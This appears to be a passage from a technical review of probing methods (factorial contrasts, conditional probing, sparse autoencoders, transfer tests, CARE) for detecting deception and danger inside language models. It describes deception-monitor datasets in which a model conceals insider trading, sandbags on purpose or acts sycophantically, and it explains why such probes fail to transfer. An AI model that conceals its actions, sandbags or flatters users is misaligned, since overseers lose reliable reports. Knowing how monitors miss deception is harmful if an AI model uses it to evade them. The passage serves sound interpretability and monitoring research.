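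They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how much depended on the combination. In some of these languages, nothing depended on it, so a word's effect and its class's effect just added up. Purely linear networks can't produce a leftover, but networks with a ReLU, the function max(0, x), still had a reliable one in 45% of the runs on these additive languages. Noise alone should have produced a leftover in about 5% of them.

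These leftovers were small, with a median of 0.6% at the widest layer, so the much larger ones in the language models probably aren't all by-products of the same kind. But a network with one hidden layer is weak evidence of how much dozens of layers would produce. It is also unclear what γ means for nouns and verbs. γ includes any consistent difference between a word's uses as a noun and as a verb, and a walk in the park differs from the act of walking in more than grammar.

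### Conditional probing

The factorial test needs examples of every combination, preferably written for the purpose. Conditional probing works with ingredients at their natural frequencies. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes for the same label. One gets the known ingredients B, with zeros in place of the activations, and the other gets B and the activations h together:

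gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

If we measure performance as negative average log loss, the gain is how many bits of uncertainty about the label the activations remove for someone who already knows B and can use only that kind of probe.

Hewitt and colleagues explain why a seemingly simpler method, probing h alone and subtracting the score of a probe on B alone, can mislead. If activations contained a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, a probe on them would do worse than a probe on the words, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the activations contain exactly the information that the words lack.

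They tested the method on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a larger model, with the context-free embedding of each word as B. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers was therefore a loss of information that the context-free embedding already supplied. For sentiment, the two methods gave almost the same results.

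For deception, B would contain falsehood and intent. A probe given only B can compute the AND of the two, so the gain is zero however strong the model's own deception signal is. If the concept were instead the XOR of the two, with all four combinations equally common, a linear probe on B would be at chance, and a product of the two that was readable from the model would add a full bit. So the gain depends on what the probe can't compute from B as well as on what the model represents.

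The activations can add more to what the ingredients predict when the ingredients come in degrees. In the earlier example with two graded ingredients, the best equal-weight probe was wrong about 8% of the time, so adding the activations could raise accuracy by up to about eight percentage points. For this reason, danger may be a better subject for conditional probing than deception.

A researcher could also fill B with the model's own estimates of falsehood and intent, taken from two other probes, instead of the true labels. But those estimates are noisy, and the activations may contain information about falsehood and intent that the estimates lack. The gain could then be positive even if the list of ingredients is complete and the activations contain nothing about deception as such.

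### Dividing variance among correlated concepts

Conditional probing still measures how well activations predict a label. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of prediction in *ICON decomposition*. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each of several concepts explains when all are considered together. They built it to catch shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer classifier's reliance on surgeons' pen marks.

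ICON first finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes that pair and repeats the search on what remains, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total. Then it divides each pair's explained variance among the original concepts. Correlated concepts explain some of the same variance, and no calculation can determine which concept it belongs to, so Rane and colleagues assign it by weight. They credit the concept with the largest weight with all the variance it can explain, the next with what it can explain of the rest, and so on. ICON reports the variance that no concept explains as a separate share.

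The test of ICON used synthetic images in which each concept's true importance could be measured by changing it. Only 15 of 100 concepts influenced the networks' activations. On an error scale from 0 to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, while the best of seven alternatives scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, where each activation is a single number, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

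A test on skin-cancer images shows the same problem with probes in a more realistic setting. Rane and colleagues audited a classifier trained without a microscope-lens artefact, using images into which they had pasted the artefact. As the artefact's correlation with melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance. ICON assigned it under 1% in the last two layers. In classifiers that had learned to use the artefact, ICON assigned it up to 43% at the output.

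The rule for dividing the overlap suits bystanders such as this artefact, but not derived concepts. Suppose the activation is again a·u + b·v, with u and v as the axes, and ICON is given labels for falsehood, intent and deception on an even mix of examples. The strongest component is a + b, which has a correlation of 0.82 with deception and 0.71 with each ingredient. Deception therefore has the largest weight and goes first, receiving a third of the layer's variance even though the model has no signal for it. If the ingredients go first instead, deception correctly receives nothing.

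Even with the right order, there may be little left to measure. In an even mix, falsehood and intent account for two-thirds of the variance in the deception label. In the earlier training mix, where falsehood and intent agree in 90% of statements, they account for 91% of it. A method that separates deception from its ingredients on such data has to rely on the other 9%, which is a good reason to first collect more statements where the two disagree.

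### Probes trained without the concept

An easier check is to measure how well a probe can detect a concept after training on images that don't contain it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For horses, for example, they trained a probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without, then collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without horses. When tested on detecting the actual object, the probes trained on false alarms averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets.

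Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the normal probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. That is likely, but the experiment can't distinguish spurious correlations from constitutive ingredients. An image that a horse probe wrongly flags may show an empty pasture, or a cow, which has four legs and a coat of hair. Similarly, a deception probe's false alarms might include both tense role-plays and honest mistakes. A probe trained on honest mistakes would learn about falsehood, which is part of deception.

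They propose three measures of what they call concept alignment. Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy after replacing each image's background with a random one. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

where v is the probe's direction, with length 1, and Δz is the change in the activation when the image changes in a way that should not matter, such as a mirror flip. The table gives averages for probes trained on 50 positive images. The third kind of probe learned to match the object's outline.

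| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-matching | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over guessing when the familiar backgrounds were gone. Some of the loss may come from the network itself, if it recognises objects less well in pasted scenes. Robustness is less informative than it looks, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any direction is nearly at right angles to any given change, which makes scores above 0.9 easy to get. The ordinary probe had such a score even though its hard accuracy was close to chance.

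The segmentation score can't be used for deception in text, because deception has no outline. Researchers can still use hard accuracy if they can change the setting of a lie while keeping the lie.

### Does a sparse autoencoder give the concept its own feature?

The methods so far need labels for the concept. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

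h ≈ b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b₀ is a constant, the dᵢ are the features, and the strengths fᵢ are zero or positive. Training penalises reconstruction error and, in the classic version, the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one activation. Even if some feature is active only on deceptive text, the autoencoder may not have found the model's own deception signal.

The penalty on active features also favors learning such a feature. Suppose each ingredient is 1 when present and 0 when absent, so the model's activation for a deceptive statement is u + v. With separate features for falsehood and intent, the strengths add up to 2. A single feature along u + v, scaled to length 1, reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If 50% of statements have both ingredients and 10% have only one, adding the combined feature lowers the average penalty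 from 1.10 to 0.81. The autoencoder would then have a "deception" feature even though the model represents only falsehood and intent.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with colours and shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. Because training favours fewer active features, a blue square gets its own feature whether or not the model represents it as anything beyond blue and square.

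Toy experiments don't settle how often this happens. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported that autoencoders trained on a very small network, whose inputs were combinations of known features, learned the combinations. In the comments, a reader argued that the supposed parts in the first dataset were not its true features, and one author agreed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reported the opposite result with synthetic activations. When the autoencoders were wide enough, an input that combined two features activated roughly the same entries as the two features presented separately.

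Real models provide better evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained another autoencoder to rewrite each feature as a sum of about four parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Another language model, given descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein.

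Leask and colleagues also moved features between dictionaries of different sizes. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed information. Others only repeated information the smaller one already had, in a finer or more combined form. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Whether deception gets its own feature may therefore depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose before training, and this applies equally to published features labelled "deception".

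### Features that multiply

A standard autoencoder can only add features, so it has no way to express a combination except by giving it an entry. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let features multiply as well. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of two features, their reconstruction includes terms of the form

zᵢ·zⱼ·wᵢⱼ

along with products of three features. Each of these terms is a γ·ab·w that the autoencoder has found by itself.

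Their main example is "Starbucks", in a sentence about beer with a shot of espresso. The active features included one for "star" and "stars" and another for coffee and tea, and the autoencoder had learned a strong product term for the pair. On the same sentence, a standard autoencoder activated a feature for company names such as Apple and Google. Koromilas and colleagues argue that a plain sum can't distinguish the coffee chain from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee.

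The strength of the product terms was barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features were active at once, so the terms don't just reflect which features occur together. The covariance of a standard autoencoder's features had a correlation of 0.82. Across four models, the best single feature for a classification task also did about 8% better on average. A language model checked 70,000 of the stronger pairs and rated 12% as a close match for the concept their two parts would suggest.

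Still, the products rarely improved reconstruction. The error fell in only three of twelve comparisons and rose in seven, though it should have fallen if the models' activations contained a lot that only products could capture. The two kinds of autoencoder differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that the products were needed.

The steering experiment is better evidence for the ingredients than for their product. To steer GPT-2 Small towards the Keystone pipeline, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" without the product term. The model then completed a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". In 71% of 324 tests, the intended word moved up the model's ranking. Adding the ingredients alone therefore often worked, though whether the effects of features generally add up in a model's behaviour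 is a separate question.

### Unstable sets of features

A researcher might apply the factorial test to lists of active features, looking for one that appears only when a statement is both false and misleading. Such a result needs a baseline, because Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective to a noun can change which features are active. They compared the features active on a noun in "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after adding an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's original features should stay active. In 200 such sequences, typically 20–60% of those features switched off, and more did so as more adjectives were added.

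In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used them. On the noun, most of these had fallen to about zero rather than far below it, which suggests that they faded rather than being actively suppressed. Autoencoders designed to prevent a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" from replacing general ones had similar losses, so such replacement probably doesn't explain the losses.

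If one harmless adjective can change a third of a noun's features, then a feature that appears only in the deceptive cell of a factorial design may just reflect the usual change in features when the wording changes. A fair comparison would count the features that appear in only one cell when the two factors are unrelated to deception, such as colour and size.

### Holism

All these methods assume that a concept either has its own part of the activation or consists of other parts. Holism about meaning rejects this assumption and holds that expressions get their meanings from their relations to one another. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends the view that language models work in this way. On this view, each word has a position in a space where words with similar meanings are close together, and only the distances between words matter.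 Two models represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Sparse autoencoders seem to challenge holism, the view that a word's meaning comes from its neighbours. If "king" is a sum of features for male, royal and leader, its meaning could come from those features instead. Grindrod answers that holism still holds as long as the features are countable.

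Holism can accommodate the fact that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same activations differently, because it treats no division as privileged. But holism is a thesis about what words mean, and a monitor has to detect deceptive statements, most of which don't contain the word "deception". A model could correctly relate that word to "lie", "bluff" and "fraud" and still have no signal that responds when someone deceives. Whether later layers respond to a combination of falsehood and intent is a causal question, and its answer doesn't depend on which theory of meaning is right.

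### Ingredients missing from the list

A leftover may belong to an ingredient that nobody listed. Suppose the model stores a dramatic tone along a direction t and has no deception signal. If 90% of the deceptive statements are dramatic but only 10% of each other kind are, the average tone, on a scale from −1 to +1, is 0.8 for deceptive statements and −0.8 for the rest. The contrast is then

0.8t + 0.8t + 0.8t − 0.8t = 1.6t

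A real deception signal of strength 1 would give a leftover of 2w, so the leftover from tone alone is 80% as long. A probe trained on that leftover would also predict deception well on the same data.

A researcher who has thought of tone can make it equally common in all four groups, or add it as a third factor and compute the contrast separately for dramatic and plain statements. Each added factor doubles the number of groups, so three factors need eight and ten need 1,024. Some groups are also hard to fill. For example, true statements meant to mislead exist, but they tend to be carefully worded, and that wording is another correlate.

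For deception, an analyst is most likely to omit conditions that are easy to confuse with falsehood and intent. One is what the speaker believes, because a speaker can try to deceive and accidentally tell the truth. Another is whether the listener has agreed to a fiction, as in a rehearsal or a game of poker. Von Klinski and colleagues' two hidden correlates, compliance with instructions and the likelihood of the answer, are also easy to omit. For danger, an analyst who lists severity and likelihood may forget who is exposed, or whether the request simply resembles those the model learned to refuse.

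If a leftover appears in both halves of the data after the known correlates are balanced, the activations are not a plain sum of the listed ingredients. The leftover is much stronger evidence for a separate signal if it also points the same way for unrelated lies. The leftovers that Houghton and colleagues found were specific to particular words. A model could similarly have one leftover for false excuses and another for false invoices, which would fit *related directions* better. A researcher can check this by computing the contrast separately for each topic and comparing the directions. Computing the contrast on the same statements with and without a question about honesty in the prompt would help to identify a *task-specific combination*, since that leftover should appear mainly when the question is present.

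## Testing a concept direction in situations unlike its training data

A transfer test, like the comparison of leftovers across topics, checks whether a finding is specific to one kind of situation. The researcher tests a trained probe in a new situation, where some examples have the concept and some don't, but the things that accompany the concept are different. A probe trained on false excuses for late homework might have learned to detect apologies or mentions of sick relatives. If it can also tell false invoices from honest ones, it has learned something more general.

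A new situation may still contain some of the cues found in the training data. Lies about homework and lies about money can both be tense, so a probe that only detects tension could pass the test. The test therefore needs near misses, which are examples that share the concept's tone or emotional charge but lack the concept. A tense, truthful confession is a near miss for deception, and a probe that flags it as readily as a lie is probably detecting tension.

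Success counts against incidental correlates, but it can't decide between *separate signal* and *ingredients only*, because a sum of constitutive ingredients can pass too.

### How a change of direction affects a probe

Let c be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let s be +1 in the training situation and −1 in the new one. Suppose the activation is

h = c·u + s·t + γ·cs·w

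where u, t and w have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The difference in means is 2(u + γw) in the training situation and 2(u − γw) in the new one. The cosine similarity of these two directions is

α = (1 − γ²)/(1 + γ²)

The product cs is an interaction between deception and the situation, and it means that deception has a different direction in each situation. The interaction in the factorial test, between falsehood and intent, has the opposite meaning for the researcher because it may be a sign of a deception signal.

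Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive what this does to a probe. Let d be the distance between the average activations with and without the concept in the new situation, and let σ be the spread of the probe's scores there. The error rate is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−αd/2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d is four times σ, the error rate is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0. With a negative α, the probe does worse than guessing.

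In real networks, α is often in between. When Yang and colleagues trained an image network on coloured shapes, its α for shape levelled off well below 1. They also proved that, in the networks they analysed, α is lower just after a nonlinear step than just before it. They found signs of the same effect in two open models. How well a probe transfers may therefore depend on where in a layer the researcher reads the activations.

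The formula assumes that the researcher adjusts the cutoff to the new situation. If every score is higher there than in training, a probe with the old cutoff may flag everything and be right only half the time, even with an α of 1. The AUROC would still be high because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. A researcher who finds accuracy near chance should check the AUROC before concluding that the direction has failed.

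### Physical stability in image networks and the brain

*Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (Pramod, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports a transfer test with a near miss, run on both artificial networks and people. A scene counted as unstable if nothing in it was moving but a nudge or a puff of wind would probably change it dramatically. The physical scenes showed block towers, objects or people, in stable and unstable versions. The near-miss scenes showed people with animals, either in peril or relatively safe.

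They first tested ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to recognise objects but not to judge stability. They trained a linear classifier on the features from its last layer to separate stable from unstable scenes. On new images of the same kind, the linear classifier was 60.1% accurate for block towers, 75% for objects and 71.4% for people. When they trained it on one kind of scene and tested it on another, accuracy was always near chance. A second network, VGG-16, gave similar results.

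Pramod and colleagues conclude that these networks have no general representation of stability. They suggest that the classifier used properties that indicate stability in only one kind of scene, such as how far each block is from the centre of the block below. They call such properties incidental, but this one is close to being part of what stability means for a tower, because a tower falls when its blocks are too far off centre. The property doesn't apply to a person leaning over a railing, who has no block below. A probe can therefore fail to transfer because an ingredient that matters in one situation has no counterpart in another.

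The networks' failure is also less conclusive than it looks, because there were only 28 images of objects and 28 of people. A classifier that guesses will get at least 19 of 28 right about 4% of the time, so it would take roughly that score to rule out guessing. A classifier that transferred weakly, with a true accuracy of 60%, would usually score lower. The classifier also kept the cutoff it had learned from its training images, so a general difference between the image sets could have hidden a shared direction. And the last layer has one number for each of 1,000 object categories, so it may have lost information about stability that earlier layers still contained.

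Thirteen people then looked at the scenes with objects, people and animals during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They were asked only to press a button when an image repeated, not to think about stability. Pramod and colleagues compared two parts of the brain. One was the ventral temporal cortex, a part of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. The other, which they call the Physics Network, consists of frontal and parietal areas that are more active when people predict where a tower will fall than when they compare the colours of its blocks.

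The brain test measured correlations between patterns of activity. If a region has a general signal for stability, its pattern for unstable objects should be more similar to its pattern for unstable people than to its pattern for stable people, and its pattern for stable objects should be more similar to the one for stable people. The table shows where the matching patterns were significantly more alike than the mismatched ones.

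| Comparison | Physics Network | Ventral temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and unstable objects | Yes | Yes |
| Stable and unstable people | Yes | Yes |
| From objects to people | Yes | No |
| People safe and in peril from animals | No | No |
| From physical scenes to animal scenes | No | No |

Both regions could distinguish stable from unstable scenes of the same kind, but only the Physics Network generalised from objects to people. The difference between the regions was itself significant (p = 0.027), although the sample was small (13 people) and the pandemic cut the experiment short.

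The animal scenes are good evidence that the Physics Network wasn't just responding to arousal. Raters found the perilous scenes more interesting than the safe ones, by a margin similar to that between unstable and stable scenes. The animal scenes also suggested movement, because a motion-sensitive visual area called MT responded more strongly to the unstable or perilous version in all three sets. Yet the Physics Network didn't distinguish perilous animal scenes from safe ones. The lack of transfer to the animal scenes adds little further evidence, because it is expected when a region has no measurable signal for peril.

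Unexpectedly, another visual region, the lateral occipital complex, generalised between people in physically unstable situations and people in danger from animals. Pramod and colleagues think the region may represent danger to people in general, or the two sets may contain similar shapes. The result may also be due to chance, because the region didn't reliably distinguish the two conditions within either set. A researcher looking for an abstract representation of danger could have presented this result as the discovery of one.

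The Physics Network was also more active overall for unstable objects and people than for stable ones, but not for people in danger from animals. Pramod and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that the brain judges stability by simulating what will happen next, since an unstable scene gives it more to simulate. The scans can't show whether people use this signal to judge stability. The study leaves open whether a network trained on many natural images of stability would develop a general signal.

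### Cross-condition generalisation

With more than two situations, a researcher can hold out different ones in turn. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a standard measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. A condition is one combination of values of the experiment's variables. The researcher trains a linear decoder (another name for a linear probe) on some of the conditions, tests it on the rest, and averages the results over all the ways of choosing the training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation also holds out examples, but they come from the same conditions as the training examples.

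The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose a brain or a model assigns each of eight conditions its own random point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear decoder trained on all eight conditions can learn any of the 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four, however arbitrary. But if it is trained on only some of the conditions, it will do no better than chance on the others, because their points are unrelated to the ones it was trained on.

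Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release or keep holding a button. Two sets of rules determined the right response to each image and whether that response earned a reward, and the set in force switched without warning. After trying one image under the new rules, a monkey did better than chance on images it hadn't yet seen under those rules, so it had inferred that all the rules had changed.

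There were eight conditions, each pairing one image with one set of rules. Just after an image appeared, the rules in force could be decoded from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, in a window that ended shortly after the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 0.9 but cross-condition generalisation was about 0.8, a difference between the two areas that an ordinary probe would have missed.

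Bernardi and colleagues also tested cross-condition generalisation on a small artificial network, which provides a clearer test because they knew what the network had learned to compute. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, ordinary decoding was nearly perfect for all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four. Cross-condition generalisation was above chance only for the two divisions the network was trained to report.

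Bernardi and colleagues also found that when the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalisation for the current rules fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas, while ordinary accuracy did not fall significantly. This doesn't show that errors depend only on the geometry, because ordinary accuracy in the prefrontal areas fell by similar amounts, 0.063 and 0.053, but with estimates about three times as uncertain.

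Language models can do a version of the same task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, replaced the images with nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". In some sessions, a model made one error after the rules switched and then answered correctly for words it hadn't yet seen under the new rules. In those sessions, the models' activations had the geometry that supports generalisation. When Zeng and Wang added a training term that pushed the higher layers towards this geometry, sessions with this kind of inference became 2.7 times as common. This is better evidence that the models use the geometry than a correlation with errors would be, although training changes many weights at once and could have helped in other ways.

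### Cues that survive the change of situation

Text is easy to rewrite, so experiments can change the situation more drastically for language models than for monkeys. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on prompts about real things, then tested it on prompts with nonsense words in their place. The probe still worked, scoring between 0.844 and 0.913. The paper's explanation is that directions from the early and middle layers still depend on the things in the stories, but by layer 24 the model has separated the causal relation from them.

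But a researcher can change the situation and still leave in the words that give away the concept. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) trained probes to distinguish moral questions framed around rules from those framed around consequences. It left out each of four data sources in turn, trained a probe on the other three, and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was at least 0.90 for three of the four sources, but only 0.594 on questions rewritten to avoid the wording of the training templates.

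The paper also tested classifiers that used only the words of the questions. Two of them, based on word frequencies, scored 1.000 on the original questions but fell to chance on the rewritten ones. The activation probe had therefore learned a little more than the templates' wording. But a simple search for words that mark each framing scored 0.750 on the rewritten questions, well above the activation probe. Any transfer test on text needs a baseline like this, because a probe can do well in a new situation by detecting a word that both situations share.

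Odd but grammatical sentences can test whether a probe detects grammar or only plausibility. Language models assign low probability to both odd and ungrammatical text, so their probabilities mix the two. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tested a grammar probe on pairs of sentences that differ in plausibility. The probe was much worse than the model's probabilities at identifying the more plausible sentence, as expected if it detects grammar. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages.

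Concept directions often transfer only partly to new situations. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. The probes generalised widely, but their accuracy was 14.0% higher on their own phenomenon in the part of the sentence that decides its grammaticality, and 6.6% higher in the final part. *Related directions* predicts this for a concept with several kinds of case. However, a single signal for grammaticality would give the same result if each probe also picked up a few cues from its own phenomenon.

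### When the information is there but the probe misses it

A failed transfer test shows that one probe, trained on one dataset, found a direction that doesn't work elsewhere. A better direction may exist in the same activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report and Insider Trading Confirm, a model may conceal that it traded on inside information. In Sandbagging, it may deliberately underperform.

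The role-play probe scored AUROCs of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then took the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the 100 directions, all at right angles to each other, along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained most of the information that the role-play probe had missed.

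Next they built a probe by adding components one at a time. At each step, they tried each remaining component, trained the probe on the role-play data and kept the one that most improved the AUROC on the target data. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table compares the results on the two harder datasets.

| Probe | Report | Sandbagging |
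|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play data could therefore have produced a probe that transferred well, if someone had known which components to use. But the best selection used labelled examples from the target, which a researcher wouldn't have for a new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without target labels. They gave a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the original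 probe and the best selection on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

These results show that failed transfer is weak evidence that a signal is absent, but they are not evidence that the model has a deception signal. A probe would also look like a weighted sum of 8 to 15 components if the model represented only ingredients. If all three datasets involved one signal, the search should have tended to choose the same components for each. On the full target datasets it chose 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five appeared in more than one set, compared with three or four expected for random sets of those sizes. This is only a rough check, because different components can contain overlapping information.

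Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset. They ran no causal tests, so it is unknown whether later layers use the selected components.

In a related experiment, Mahadik and Skapars (*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, 2026) chose the components without any examples from the training or target datasets. They had a model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker, then computed the principal components of the model's average activations for each character. Between most pairs of deception datasets, probes that used only the first three components transferred better than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

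The same method gave a different result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Restricting the probes to the characters' components improved transfer between the clusters. The clusters may reflect two kinds of sycophancy with partly different directions in the model, as in *related directions*, but datasets in the same cluster may just resemble each other in format. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters come from the model or from the way they built the components.

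### CARE: a shared direction and one for each context

A probe may fail to transfer because it learned a spurious cue, or because the model encodes the concept differently in each context. Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) is meant to distinguish these two causes. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) label each training example with its context as well as whether the concept is present. The context might be the prompt's style, its source or the group of people it is about.

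CARE fits a shared direction w₀ for all contexts and an extra direction w_z for each one. It then removes from each w_z the part that points along w₀. If w₀ has length 1, what remains is

r_z = w_z − (w_z·w₀)w₀

This residual is at right angles to the shared direction, so it can't repeat what the shared direction already contains. CARE scales it to length 1 as well and computes two scores:

shared score = w₀·h + b

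combined score = w₀·h + r_z·h + b′

The shared score doesn't require the context, and the combined score does, because it needs to know which residual to use.

Training minimises a weighted sum of up to three losses. The joint loss measures how well the combined score predicts the concept. The residual loss measures how well each residual alone predicts the concept in its own context, which stops the residuals from becoming uninformative. An optional penalty discourages the shared score from working much better in some contexts than in others. The penalty can be the variance of the loss across contexts or the gap between the worst context's loss and the average. In a comparison without the penalty, the shared score was 79.4% accurate on average with the joint loss alone and 83.5% with both the joint and residual losses. With only the residual loss, it was near chance because nothing trained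 the shared direction.

Karlekar and colleagues trained the method on data where the context almost perfectly predicted the concept, then tested it on data where that relationship was reversed. In one task, the concept was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the context was whether the sentence was simple ("The boy") or had a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause and 95% of singular subjects came without one. In the reversed test, both figures were 5%. In another task, the concept was whether a request was harmful, and the context was whether its wording was direct or adversarial, such as role-play. The table compares the method's accuracy before and after the reversal with that of logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

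| Task and model | Logistic regression | CARE, shared score | CARE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | 92.9% → 7.2% | 99.0% → 79.4% | 93.3% → 6.1% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | 94.5% → 46.5% | 91.0% → 81.5% | 96.7% → 43.4% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 94.6% → 33.6% | 95.9% → 44.5% | 95.8% → 42.0% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 94.1% → 37.2% | 93.6% → 51.5% | 94.2% → 47.3% |

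A probe that detected only the context would fall from 95% to 5% accuracy, so logistic regression on Ministral had learned almost nothing but the context. The combined score failed in the same way, even though it used the correct context for each example. This is because 95% of the training subjects in the relative-clause context were plural, so a residual that gives every sentence in that context a high score is right 95% of the time in training. The shared score held up well on Ministral and Gemma. On Qwen it beat logistic regression but was no better than guessing.

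The shared direction also transferred to a new dataset. Karlekar and colleagues tested the directions for harmful requests on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark that they had not used in training. On Gemma, the shared score was 79.7% accurate, against 66.5% for the best method other than CARE. The gains on Qwen were smaller, 64.7% against 61.7% at layer 10 and 67.9% against 64.4% at layer 15. Using the context made the probe worse here too, and the combined score was only 64.7% accurate on Gemma. These results measure how well a direction transfers, not whether it detects danger or only the kinds of request that the model learned to refuse.

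### The swap cost

The residuals could contain part of the concept or only a clue to the context. To find out, Karlekar and colleagues give each example the residual of a different context:

swap cost = accuracy with the correct residual − accuracy with the swapped one

Swapping the residuals should change little if they contain nothing about the concept, but it should make the results much worse if the concept has a different direction in each context.

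They checked this on GPT-2 activations to which they had added a concept of their own, so they knew the right answer. They trained with a strong link between concept and context and tested with the link reversed. The table gives the accuracies in the four cases for the version of CARE that penalises variance across contexts.

| What predicts the concept | Swap cost | Logistic regression | CARE, correct residual |
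|---|---|---|---|
| A shared direction only; the difference between contexts is spurious | Near zero | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| A shared direction and a separate one for each context | Small | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same, but the separate directions partly oppose the shared one | Large | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| A separate direction for each context, with no useful shared one | Large | 54.1% | 96.4% |

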